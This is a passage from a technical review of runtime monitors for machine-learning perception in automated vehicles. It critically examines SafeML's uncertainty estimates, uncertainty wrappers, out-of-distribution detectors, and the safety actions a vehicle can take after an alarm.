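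Farhad and colleagues calibrated the curves on GTSRB images with artificial fog and frost, and half of the altered images had both. They then computed the SCUE for batches of 50 separate images in three settings: fog and frost, frost and snow, and motion blur and defocus blur. Neither type of blur occurred in calibration. The monitor rejected a batch if its SCUE was above 0.5. A rejection was false if the classifier had misread less than half of the batch, and an acceptance was a miss if the classifier had misread more than half.

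Each cell gives the number of false rejections out of all rejections, followed by the number of missed batches. DTS is a version of the Wasserstein distance that puts more weight on extreme values.

| Distance | Fog and frost | Frost and snow | Motion and defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0 of 11; 1 | 7 of 14; 3 | 5 of 13; 0 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 3 of 9; 2 | 6 of 12; 2 | 7 of 15; 0 |
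| Anderson-Darling | 4 of 10; 2 | 10 of 16; 2 | 7 of 15; 0 |
| Wasserstein | 7 of 14; 2 | 13 of 20; 1 | 8 of 16; 0 |
| DTS | 9 of 17; 1 | 14 of 19; 3 | 17 of 23; 1 |
| Epps-Singleton | 4 of 11; 1 | 6 of 10; 4 | 9 of 16; 0 |

Kolmogorov-Smirnov seems to do best in the familiar setting, but its result there is inconsistent with the rest of the table. It has 11 rejections, none of them false, and one missed batch, which makes 12 bad batches in total. The other five distances give totals of eight or nine, although the total should be the same for every distance if all were tested on the same data. If there were eight bad batches and the monitor missed one, four of its 11 rejections were false. Its share of false rejections would then be almost the same as in the unfamiliar setting, where five of its 13 rejections were false and it missed no batches.

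Eight bad batches are also too few to measure how often the monitor misses one. A monitor that misses 30% of bad batches would catch all eight about 6% of the time. The batches came from a sliding window, so neighbouring ones may share images, and there may be even fewer independent cases. The paper doesn't give the total number of good batches, so readers cannot calculate the false-alarm rate.

Farhad and colleagues say they chose the cut-off of 0.5 arbitrarily. It is very lenient, because a batch in which the classifier misreads 24 of 50 signs counts as good. When they lowered the cut-off to 0.4 and counted a batch as bad if accuracy was below 60%, Kolmogorov-Smirnov rejections in the fog and frost setting rose from 11 to 139. Sixteen of the 139 were false, and the monitor missed 15 bad batches. With the other distances, it missed 21 to 29. These counts are large enough to be informative,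 but they report them only for the familiar setting.

The SCUE clearly does better here than SafeML's retuned fixed thresholds, which missed at least 100 bad batches. The improvement came from setting the cutoff on batches with known error rates, not from the graded output. If the curve always rises, "uncertainty above 0.4" is the same test as "distance above a certain value", so developers could set an ordinary distance threshold with the same procedure.

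The paper describes Kolmogorov-Smirnov as the most conservative distance, meaning that it rejects few batches, and Wasserstein and DTS as the most aggressive. This order also depends on the cut-off, since at 0.4 the monitor rejected more batches with Kolmogorov-Smirnov than with Wasserstein. Farhad and colleagues suggest the conservative distances when a false negative is especially serious. If a false negative means a missed bad batch, this advice is backwards, because a monitor that rejects fewer batches usually misses more bad ones.

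Fraunhofer IESE's later demonstration, *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, used 1,500 calibration batches of 50 images. The SCUE was between 0 and 0.11 for ten ordinary GTSRB batches and between 0.88 and 1 for ten batches of photographed house numbers. This was an easy test because a traffic-sign classifier has no correct answer for a house number.

The institute also tried a person detector trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. Batches from COCO had values between 0.01 and 0.15, and batches from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, had values between 0.43 and 0.47. A cut-off of 0.5 would have accepted every Cityscapes batch. With the 1% limit from the school example, the monitor would have raised an alarm on all ten ordinary COCO batches. The institute did not report how many mistakes the detector made in either collection, so it is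 unclear whether these values are accurate. Tests at cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.5 do not show whether the values are accurate enough for a school, where the limit would be far lower.

### Uncertainty wrappers

In 2019, Kläs and Sembach introduced the uncertainty wrapper, another way to produce a graded estimate. The wrapper is software that surrounds a learned component and estimates the probability that the component's output is wrong, without using its internal workings. It distinguishes errors that remain under good conditions (model fit) from those caused by problems such as rain or a dirty lens (input quality) and those caused by use outside the intended conditions (scope compliance).

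For input quality, the wrapper uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about measured conditions. The first question might be whether rain exceeds a certain intensity, and the next whether the sign is more than 15 metres away. Each path ends in a leaf, a group of situations with similar error rates. The developers build the tree on one dataset and measure each leaf's error rate on another. Unlike the SCUE's calibration set, this second dataset has to be representative of real driving, with good and bad conditions in realistic proportions.

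The wrapper reports an upper bound on each leaf's error rate, so leaves with little data get a higher value. The Wilson score is a common way to compute such a bound. In the form given in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), with *p* as the observed error rate in *n* independent cases, the upper limit is:

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) + *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

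For a one-sided bound at 99.9% confidence, *z* is 3.09. A leaf with 200 images and no errors would get an uncertainty of 4.6%, and it would need about 1,300 images without an error to reach 0.72%. The SCUE has no such margin because its curve runs through the middle of the calibration points, so many batches have more errors than it indicates. *Estimation of Confidence Bounds in Binary Classification* (2026) extends the Wilson score to error rates that vary smoothly with other quantities. Developers could try this method on the SCUE, with distance as the quantity.

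Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested wrappers on GTSRB, using a series of ten images for each sign. They added nine kinds of defect to the images, such as rain, darkness, haze and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. The classifier misclassified 7.9% of the images. Taking a majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

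The wrapper then estimated the uncertainty of the vote, partly from how well the earlier answers agreed. It gave its lowest value, 0.72%, to 65.9% of the cases, at 99.9% confidence. Multiplying the uncertainties of successive images produced the most overconfident estimates in the study. Two images with 10% uncertainty each would give 1%, but this assumes that their errors are independent, and the same fog can cause both.

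The same dependence casts doubt on the 99.9% confidence. Groß and colleagues calibrated the wrapper on series from only 392 physical signs, each altered in 28 ways. If they computed the bounds as though all these images were independent, the real confidence is lower.

A decision tree also makes the estimate jump. If the tree splits on whether a pedestrian is within 15 metres, the uncertainty can change sharply between 14.9 and 15.1 metres. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) tested five smoother models on a pedestrian detector in CARLA. All five gave much more overconfident estimates than the plain tree. The best, a random forest (which averages many trees), had a slightly better overall score but often underestimated the detector's errors. The SCUE's smooth curve therefore doesn't show that its values are more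 accurate than a wrapper's.

These studies provide little evidence about scope compliance. Groß and colleagues left that part of the wrapper out because all their data came from inside the intended scope. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, did the same with a classifier for blood cells. A simple scope check for a car could use GPS to tell whether it is still in Germany.

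Farhad and colleagues propose the SCUE for this missing part, but the SCUE estimates the error rate, while the wrapper needs the probability *q* that the vehicle is outside the scope. The wrapper can combine *q* with the error rate *f* inside the scope as *f* × (1 − *q*) + *q*. Suppose that fog is within the scope and causes 30% errors, and that both the decision tree and the SCUE estimate this correctly. Using the SCUE as *q* would give 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3, or 51%, because the formula would count the same errors twice. Developers would first have to recalibrate the SCUE to estimate the probability of being out of scope.

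### Starting from hazards

Neither the SCUE nor the wrapper accounts for the consequences of an error. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from the possible accidents. Its example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

The first step is to list what the car must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and which parts of the operational design domain (ODD) each ability depends on. A hazard analysis then identifies events that could lead to a collision, and a fault tree breaks these down into causes. For a failure to detect an object, these causes include rain, fog, snow, light, the angle of the sun and the car's speed. Each condition is divided into measurable levels. For example, the most severe fog level is visibility below 60 metres, and heavy rain starts at 0.77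 centimetres per hour.

They turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities. The network also includes how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how thoroughly the developers tested the detector, and the detector's own uncertainty. They estimate that uncertainty by running the detector several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. During the drive, the software enters the current weather, road type and speed into the network and calculates a confidence value.

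This method can treat a road near a school differently from an empty road, because the hazard analysis includes pedestrians and the car's speed. However, it can react only to conditions that someone has listed and the car can measure. A statistical distance may also react to an unlisted condition, such as a new kind of glare, although it does not identify the cause.

The probabilities in the network are also uncertain. Experts set most of them at first, and developers can later refine them with simulation data. In the published example of ODD limits learned from simulations, two rules conflict. For a car at 60 km/h in dry weather, under the same light, fog and sun, one rule places the car outside the ODD and the other places it inside. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA with changing weather but did not compare its confidence values with how often the detector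 was right.

### Calibration when the next shift is unknown

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if it matches the actual error rate. For example, the classifier should misread 20% of the images across all batches with an estimate of 20%. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) explains that developers can check calibration only for a group of estimates. The result therefore depends on which conditions the group covers.

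For the SCUE, let *k* stand for each kind of shift in the calibration data. At distance *D*, the fitted curve approximates:

*u*(*D*) = Σ *P*(*k* | *D*) × *e*ₖ(*D*)

*P*(*k* | *D*) is the share of calibration batches at that distance that have shift *k*, and *e*ₖ(*D*) is their average error rate. If fog and frost are equally common among the batches at a distance of 0.15, with error rates of 40% and 20%, the SCUE is 30%. A new camera might produce the same distance with a 1% error rate, and a redesigned sign with a 90% error rate. The estimate would be 30% in both cases, and calibrating on more fog and frost batches would not correct it.

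Experiments with classifiers' confidence scores have found such differences between shifts. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared corrupted images with images of unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, matched so that accuracy fell equally on both. Average confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the corrupted images but by only 9.9 on the unfamiliar subtypes. If developers fitted a curve that converts confidence into accuracy on corrupted images, it would therefore overestimate accuracy on unfamiliar subtypes. The study did not measure statistical distances, but a SCUE calibrated on fog could fail in the same way when a new type of sign appears.

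Calibrating a network on clean data does not make its confidence reliable on corrupted data either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling on satellite images. This method adjusts a network's confidence by dividing its scores by a constant. With heavy artificial cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before the adjustment and 0.403 after it. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that stronger corruption increased this gap for every method it tested, including its own, which did best among those that used no out-of-distribution data.

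The SCUE's third test setting covers a mild unknown shift. Motion blur and defocus blur were new to the monitor, but like fog and frost they are software filters that degrade the whole image. A harder test would calibrate on filters and evaluate on foreign signs or another camera. Developers could also leave out each kind of shift in turn, fit the curve on the others, and report the largest underestimate of the error rate. This would show how far off the estimate can be for the kinds of shift they have collected, but it would not bound the error for other kinds.

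Kläs and three colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. Developers can measure the false-alarm rate of a detector such as SafeML using only normal data, but they cannot collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so they cannot know what share of out-of-scope situations the detector will catch. Kläs and colleagues recommend such detectors as a last line of defence but question the use of their detection rates in a numerical safety argument.

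They accept a numerical estimate for the GPS check because it covers a known way of leaving the scope. In their example, half of all out-of-scope use happens outside Germany and the check detects 99% of that half, so it catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope use.

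## Monitors that judge each input separately

One strange image barely changes the statistics of a batch. In a batch of 120 frames, a single frame can move an ECDF by at most 1/120, or 0.008, whereas a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance must reach about 0.11 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if every other frame matched the training data perfectly, it would take about 14 strange frames to reach that distance. At 30 frames per second, 14 frames take almost half a second, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 16 metres.

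A single-input monitor scores each image, or each object that a detector reports, separately and can raise an alarm immediately. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of inputs that such a monitor should detect. A sign classifier trained on pictures from Nevada might receive an image of a European sign, a sign in the rain, or a billboard with an elephant. The classifier has to assign one of its own classes to every image, including the billboard.

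### What the monitors measure

| Monitor | Input | Score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or energy | The network's class scores | How clearly one class wins, or how large the scores are overall | The network is wrong but confident |
| Feature distance | Values from an inner layer | Distance from the training images | A misread image resembles ordinary images of the wrong class |
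| Activation pattern | Values from an inner layer | Whether the values stay within their recorded ranges | Familiar values occur in a new combination |
| Reconstruction error | The image | Difference between the image and a rebuilt copy | The copy of a familiar but detailed image is poor |
| Consistency | Outputs from successive frames, several sensors or several models | Size of the disagreement | All the sources make the same mistake |

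A classifier computes a raw score *z* for each class and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Its confidence is the largest share. An energy monitor uses the same scores but looks at their overall size:

confidence = largest e^*z* / sum of all e^*z*

energy = −ln(sum of all e^*z*)

For example, one image might receive the scores 10, 5 and 5, and another 2, −3 and −3. The confidence is 98.7% for both, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. The energy is about −10 for the first image and −2 for the second. Familiar images tend to produce large scores and therefore low energy, so the monitor would rate the second image as more likely to be unfamiliar. It would still miss an unfamiliar image that produces a large score for the wrong class.

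Developers can also train several networks, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and measure how much the answers vary. Hodge and colleagues consider these approximations inadequate for most safety-critical use during operation, though useful for testing before release.

Feature-distance monitors compare the inner values of the network with those it produced for the training images. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. If *x* is the list of features for the new image, *μ* the average list for one class and *Σ* the covariance matrix of the features, the distance *d* is given by:

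*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

The monitor calculates this for every class and keeps the smallest result. With two features *a* and *b* that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes:

*d*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*) / (1 − *r*²)

If *r* is 0.9, the two features normally rise and fall together. An image with the values (2, 2) has a *d*² of 4.2 and a distance of about 2.1, while one with the values (2, −2) has a *d*² of 80 and a distance of about 8.9. A monitor that checked one feature at a time would treat the two images alike, because their individual values are equally unusual. The Mahalanobis distance is much larger for the second image because its combination of values hardly ever occurs in training.

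This distance works poorly when the images of a class form separate groups. If a brightness feature is near 1 in night images and near 9 in daylight images, the average is about 5. A new image with a value of 5 then has a distance of zero, although no training image looks like it. A nearest-neighbour monitor avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the most similar training images, which here is about 4. However, the vehicle has to store and search the features of all training images. For the 39,209 training images of GTSRB with 100 features each, that is almost four million numbers.

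An activation-pattern monitor needs less storage. In its simplest form, it records the smallest and largest value of each feature for each class. These limits form a box for each class, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new image's features fall outside the box. Like a convex hull, the box can include large regions without any training data. Developers can reduce this problem by grouping the training images and drawing a smaller box around each group.

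A reconstruction monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. After training on familiar images, it should rebuild similar ones accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. But it can also rebuild ordinary details badly, as it did with the speed-limit sign in Cai and Koutsoukos's braking test. Hodge and colleagues note that the reconstruction error is less reliable for images near the edge of the training distribution, and that adding the Mahalanobis distance between the compressed versions helps.

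Consistency monitors do not need a record of the training data. If a detector reports a car in one frame, nothing in the next and the same car in the third, at least one of those results is probably wrong. Monitors can also compare the outputs of different sensors or models. Aslam and colleagues compare the class, distance and size of each object that their models report, but only inside a safety zone around the vehicle, because comparing every object would be impractical. A disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong, and fog can make a camera and a lidar disagree just because it affects them differently.

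### No monitor is best at everything

Azeem and colleagues compared 19 monitors on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They measured how often each monitor rated a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. A Mahalanobis monitor scored 100% on digits with inverted colours and 97% on Japanese characters, but only 66% on noisy digits and 49% on digits with higher contrast.

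Some of the published scores probably have the wrong sign. Energy and the largest raw class score should rank images in nearly the same order, because the largest score dominates the sum used to compute energy. Yet their results always add up to 100%, as they would if one ranking were reversed: 65% and 35% for noise, 21% and 79% for inverted colours, 82% and 18% for Japanese characters. The overall conclusion still holds, because even if each monitor's scores are reversed wherever that improves its result, none of the 19 monitors scores above 62% on all five kinds of unfamiliar image in the main comparison.

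On driving data, a detector's confidence can be worse than chance at revealing its errors. When Yatbaz and colleagues used their lidar detector's highest confidence score in each frame to find frames with a missed object, it scored 44% on the same scale. They suggest that frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, so at least one of the others is likely to get a high score. The missed object itself may produce no output to score.

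A nearest-neighbour monitor, which averaged the squared distances from the detector's internal values to those of the 50 nearest error-free training frames, scored 62%. The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues trained scored 69% with one frame and 70% with four. Values from the early and middle layers worked best, and adding those from a later stage made the result worse. SafeML's traffic-sign version takes its features from the last layer, so its developers have a reason to test earlier layers too, although the best layers may differ between a lidar detector and a sign classifier.

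Developers can also take features from large general-purpose image networks. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared several such networks, and the results varied widely even within the same family. Hodge and colleagues warn that these networks were trained on huge image collections and may already have seen the supposedly unfamiliar test data. A good test result could then overstate how well they would recognise something new.

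Researchers are still building tests that resemble driving more closely. *WayPOP* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for tracking objects in panoramic scenes, including objects from unknown classes. According to Hodge and colleagues, few studies of OOD detection report computation time, and even fewer report the maximum, which vehicle designers need to know.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

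Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that most of this research pursues the wrong target. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects every input from outside the training distribution, whichever network it protects, so it can reject inputs that the network handles correctly and accept others that the network gets wrong. A perfect out-of-model-scope monitor rejects exactly the inputs on which its particular network is wrong, which removes all the errors and keeps all the correct answers.

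They also object that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. When they made small photographs two, three and four times as bright, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% respectively. The images don't become out-of-distribution at any obvious point in this series. By contrast, it is clear for any labelled image whether the network's answer is correct.

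To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD monitor by rejecting every test image they knew to be unfamiliar and accepting all the others. They tested it on two networks and 27 test sets, with the same image collections and kinds of threat that Dang and colleagues later used to study thresholds. Even when the unfamiliar images came from unknown classes, this monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed a larger share when the threat was an altered image or a deliberate attack.

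The network misreads 6.3% of the original photographs and 44.8% of those made three times as bright. Suppose it receives equal numbers of each. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would reject all the bright images and accept all the originals. It would catch 88% of the network's errors, but 55% of the answers it rejected would be correct.

The result would be much worse if unfamiliar images were rare, as they are on most drives. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the network always misreads it. With 93.7% accuracy on familiar images, the network also misreads about 63 of the other 999. The perfect OOD monitor catches only one of these 64 errors. Even if the network were 99% accurate on familiar images, the monitor would still miss about ten of every eleven errors.

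Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether they had to detect the networks' errors or unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, OOD) images. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who relied on OOD results might therefore choose the wrong monitor.

They advise leaving misclassified training images out of the monitor's reference data. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but many of these were outliers that made the boxes much larger. Without such images, the box monitor caught 77% of the errors on average instead of 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were still justified. SafeML's developers could also remove misclassified images from the TSS, but this would probably matter less, because 127 images in 50,000 hardly change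 an ECDF.

Guérin and colleagues say that it is easy to evaluate monitors by whether they detect the model's errors, because labelled datasets are available. However, this works only for threats that those datasets contain. There are no labelled images of a road sign that has not been designed yet, or of a camera fault that has never occurred. In such cases, developers cannot train or test a monitor to predict which answers will be wrong, but the monitor can still detect that the input is unlike the training data.

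Hodge and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs also matter because a safety case covers only the intended operating conditions. Outside those conditions, there is no evidence that the system is safe, even if it happens to work. But they accept that unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. For example, a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should not stop because a ceiling is black.

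The two positions are compatible. Guérin and colleagues object mainly to how researchers evaluate monitors, and they want unfamiliar images included in tests that count errors. Where labels exist, developers should therefore choose monitors by the errors they catch. They can keep a separate check for unfamiliar inputs to guard against threats they have no labels for, as long as the vehicle can tolerate the check's false alarms.

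### Three monitors in series

Dario and colleagues, whose team includes three of the researchers behind the 2022 paper, combine these approaches in one framework. They assign a monitor to each of three threats:

- The ODD monitor looks for conditions in which the system is not meant to operate.
- The OOD monitor looks for inputs that are inside the ODD but unlike the training data.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network has made an error, including on familiar data.

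The ODD and OOD monitors run before the network, and the out-of-model-scope monitor runs after it because it needs the network's internal values or output. Dario and colleagues tested the framework on their runway detector for landing aircraft, not on road vehicles. The ODD monitor checked position and attitude, the OOD monitor checked four image properties, and the out-of-model-scope monitor used boxes built from correct detections.

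The detector made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. The table gives the share of all images each monitor rejected and the share of the errors it caught. A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same value in both columns.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

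On these images, the ODD and OOD monitors did little better than random rejection, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other, since together they caught about half of the errors. But the monitors also rejected images that the detector had handled correctly, and these made up 31% of all images. The team considers the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

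The results changed when the team degraded the images. With heavy noise, the detector failed on 82% of them. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of the errors because the noise affected the network's internal values, which that monitor relied on. This supports keeping a check that does not depend on the network.

The OOD monitor also had problems, because its four properties reacted much more strongly to heavy fog than to a blur that did the detector more harm. In heavy fog, the detector failed on 29% of the images, but the monitor rejected 95%. A medium-strength blur like that of frosted glass nearly doubled the detector's failure rate, to 39%, but the monitor rejected only 19% of the images, about the same as without any blur.

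### A monitor that names the conditions

A distance or energy score does not explain what went wrong. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that gives its result as readable rules. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can belong to a category to some degree.

The developers first run the object detector on labelled images and record whether it makes a mistake on each one. They also describe the conditions in each image, such as the weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. The monitor learns from these descriptions and does not require the detector's internal values.

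It sorts similar conditions into groups called data clouds. Each cloud has a prototype *p*, which is the average of its members, and a spread *σ*. The degree to which new conditions *o* belong to the cloud is:

membership = 1 / (1 + (distance between *o* and *p*)² / *σ*²)

If brightness were the only condition, with a prototype of 18 and a spread of 10, an image with a brightness of 28 would have a membership of 0.5. At a brightness of 48, the membership would fall to 0.1.

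Each cloud has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, then the detector is reliable (or unreliable)". The monitor trains on one image at a time. It predicts whether the detector made a mistake, compares the prediction with the recorded result and updates its rules. If the conditions do not belong to any existing cloud, it creates a new one. It also merges or removes clouds that contribute little. When developers retrain the detector, they can continue from the existing monitor instead of starting again.

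Salvi and colleagues applied this to a widely used object detector and images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. They trained the monitor on 6,127 images and obtained ten clouds, eight of which predicted reliable detection. The other two covered clear nights on city streets with poor visibility, and overcast days on city streets with certain values of brightness, contrast and clearness. An engineer can read these rules and exclude the conditions from the ODD, which they could not do with a distance alone.

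The published exclusion is hard to use because it lists single values, such as a brightness of 18.167, that will almost never recur exactly. A vehicle would need a range around each value. The paper also gives nearly the same three visibility values for a clear highway in daytime, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. The other eight clouds are "reliable" only in a relative sense, since Salvi and colleagues put their misperception rate at about 23%.

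The monitor judges only the conditions it receives, so it would produce the same output for an empty street and for one with an overturned truck if weather, light and image quality were the same. When the team tested it as a runtime monitor, it raised few false alarms but caught few of the detector's errors.

### Learning from deliberately degraded data

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) create the bad conditions themselves. They list the factors that could harm the component's performance, apply them to clean images at several strengths, and measure the component's accuracy at each combination. They then label the images with a safety level based on that accuracy, train a second network to recognise the level from an image, and test this network as the monitor.

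Their example uses 4,110 GTSRB images of seven speed limits and a classifier that reads 98% of them correctly. They added haze by mixing each pixel with a fixed colour:

new pixel = (1 − *ε*) × old pixel + *ε* × haze colour

At *ε* = 0 the image is unchanged, and at *ε* = 1 only the haze colour remains. Combining five strengths of haze with five of blur gave 25 versions of each image, or 102,750 images in total.

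The labels depend on the classifier's accuracy for each of the 25 combinations. The vehicle may drive normally if accuracy is above 70%, must limit its speed if it is between 40% and 70%, and must stop or hand over control if it is below 40%. Fifteen combinations fell into the first group, seven into the second and three into the third. A threshold of 70% is lenient for normal driving, because the classifier may misread up to three out of ten signs.

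The monitor classified 92% of the test images correctly. Always choosing "normal" would have achieved 60%, so it clearly learned to recognise the degradation. But the team mixed all versions of the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so the monitor could be trained on one hazy version of an image and tested on a slightly hazier version of it. The test also included only the kinds and strengths of degradation used in training.

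Each image gets the label of its whole group, even if the classifier gets that image right. The monitor therefore estimates how well the classifier works in such conditions, not whether its current answer is right. Like a batch monitor, it is better suited to conditions such as fog than to a single unusual sign, but it needs only one image.

Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that real degradation is less uniform than the degradation in their study. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a raindrop blurs only part of the image. The monitor also cannot be expected to recognise a foreign sign, which in good light shows neither haze nor blur.

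### Running batch and single-input monitors together

Hodge and colleagues say that monitoring must detect both individual strange inputs and gradual changes across many inputs. They describe a system from the company Striveworks that does both with one set of features, which an autoencoder produces by compressing each input. The system uses the Mahalanobis distance to assess inputs individually, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises tests to compare groups of them with the reference data. Sharing features this way in a vehicle would save computation, but a fault in them could cause errors in both monitors.

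The batch test is still useful because it can detect small shifts that rarely trigger the single-input monitor. Suppose an image's score normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the single-input monitor raises an alarm above 3. If thin haze raises the average score by 0.5, the share of images that cause an alarm rises from 0.13% to only 0.62%. But the average of 50 independent images has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a rise of 0.5 is easy to detect. Most of this advantage disappears if the 50 images are nearly identical frames.

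| Situation | Single-input monitor | Batch monitor |
|---|---|---|
| An overturned truck appears | Can react to the first frame | Hardly changes |
| Thin haze covers the road | Rarely reacts | Reacts once the batch is large and varied enough |
| The car moves from mixed traffic to a road with only trucks | Stays quiet, because each truck is familiar | May react to the changed mixture |
| The classifier confidently misreads a familiar-looking sign | Usually stays quiet, unless another source disagrees | Stays quiet |

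When the monitors disagree, the pattern can help identify the cause. A large batch distance with normal scores for every image suggests that the mix of images has changed, not the images themselves. This happens on a sunny day if 30% of the TSS is night images, and it is usually harmless. If the individual scores have all risen slightly as well, haze or a dirty lens is more likely.

Single-input monitors need much stricter thresholds than their research results suggest. At 30 frames per second, the common threshold that accepts 95% of normal images would cause 90 false alarms a minute. Even the 0.13% rate in the haze example would cause about 146 an hour. Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several high-risk inputs before giving a warning. This would remove isolated false alarms, but not those that a harmless object causes in every frame until the car has passed it.

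## Choosing and carrying out a safety action

After an alarm, the vehicle's software must choose a safety action, and the vehicle must complete it before the unreliable output causes harm. A wrong output is not always dangerous. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a detector that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck while the car still keeps a safe distance from it. The right action therefore depends on the traffic and the time available as well as on the monitor's result.

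### SafeML's three branches

SafeML can accept the classifier's output, collect more data, or hand over to a human. In SafeML II, Aslansefat and colleagues have the vehicle collect more data when the result misses the threshold by about 5%. The vehicle can then also check the reading against a stored map or with nearby vehicles. Safety experts can change the 5% margin, for which the team knew of no published standard.

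Accepting the output takes no extra time, but the batch describes the last few seconds of driving, and fog may have begun since then.

Collecting more images helps only if the new ones are better. A sign in fog becomes clearer as the car approaches, so the car may be able to identify it after waiting a second. But if the sign first becomes legible at 60 metres, the car passes it 4.3 seconds later at 50 km/h and 2.2 seconds later at 100 km/h. If the lens is dirty, later images may be no better. A map lookup is almost immediate, but the map may lack a temporary speed limit at roadworks. Nearby vehicles can help only if they can communicate with the car. If they run the same classifier in the same fog, they may make the same mistake.

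Handing over to the driver takes the longest. Aslansefat and colleagues assume that the driver has enough time to decide, but concede that there may sometimes be too little time and that SafeML II cannot be used in those cases. They leave the question of how much reaction time is necessary to later research. If a driver needs seven seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, the car travels 97 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 233 metres at 120 km/h. By then the car has passed the sign, so the driver can no longer read it but can still take over for the rest of the drive through the fog.

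For any action to work, its steps must fit into the time available:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act ≤ time until harm

Sharifi and colleagues try to estimate the right-hand side. They forecast a safety metric, a number that shows how close the system is to breaking a safety requirement. For an aircraft that must stay within five metres of a runway's centreline, the metric is:

*y* = distance from the centreline − 5 metres

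The metric is negative while the aircraft is safe and reaches zero at the limit. The software predicts a range of future values from the component's recent outputs and the operating conditions, and uses the pessimistic end of that range. In tests on the aircraft and on a car that had to keep its lane, the best model was most accurate when it predicted exactly the minimum reaction time ahead. This is a further disadvantage of handover, because a slow action needs an earlier warning, and earlier warnings are less accurate.

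### Actions the vehicle can take by itself

Between carrying on and handing over, there are several other actions, each with its own preconditions.

| Action | Precondition | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed | Traffic behind has room to react | A faster vehicle runs into the car |
| Widen the gap to the car ahead | Enough time to fall back | Another car moves into the gap |
| Use a second perception channel | The channel can do the same task in the present conditions | Both channels make the same mistake |
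| Switch to a simpler, verified controller | The car is still in a state that this controller can handle | The controller receives wrong inputs |
| Ask a remote assistant | A connection, a free assistant and several seconds | The advice is late or wrong |
| Move to a minimal risk condition | A safe place within reach, and enough working perception to get there | The car stops somewhere dangerous |

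Lowering the speed is useful even when the vehicle doesn't know which output is wrong. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which is reasonable for a wet road, the car needs 72 metres to stop from 80 km/h and 44 metres from 60 km/h. If visibility is 60 metres, the car can stop within that distance from any speed up to 72 km/h. This calculation requires an estimate of visibility but not the speed-limit sign.

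At 60 km/h, a car that slows by 5 km/h needs about 12 seconds to widen the gap to the vehicle ahead from one second (17 metres) to two seconds (33 metres). It should therefore begin when conditions start to get worse, rather than waiting until an emergency is close.

### A second perception channel

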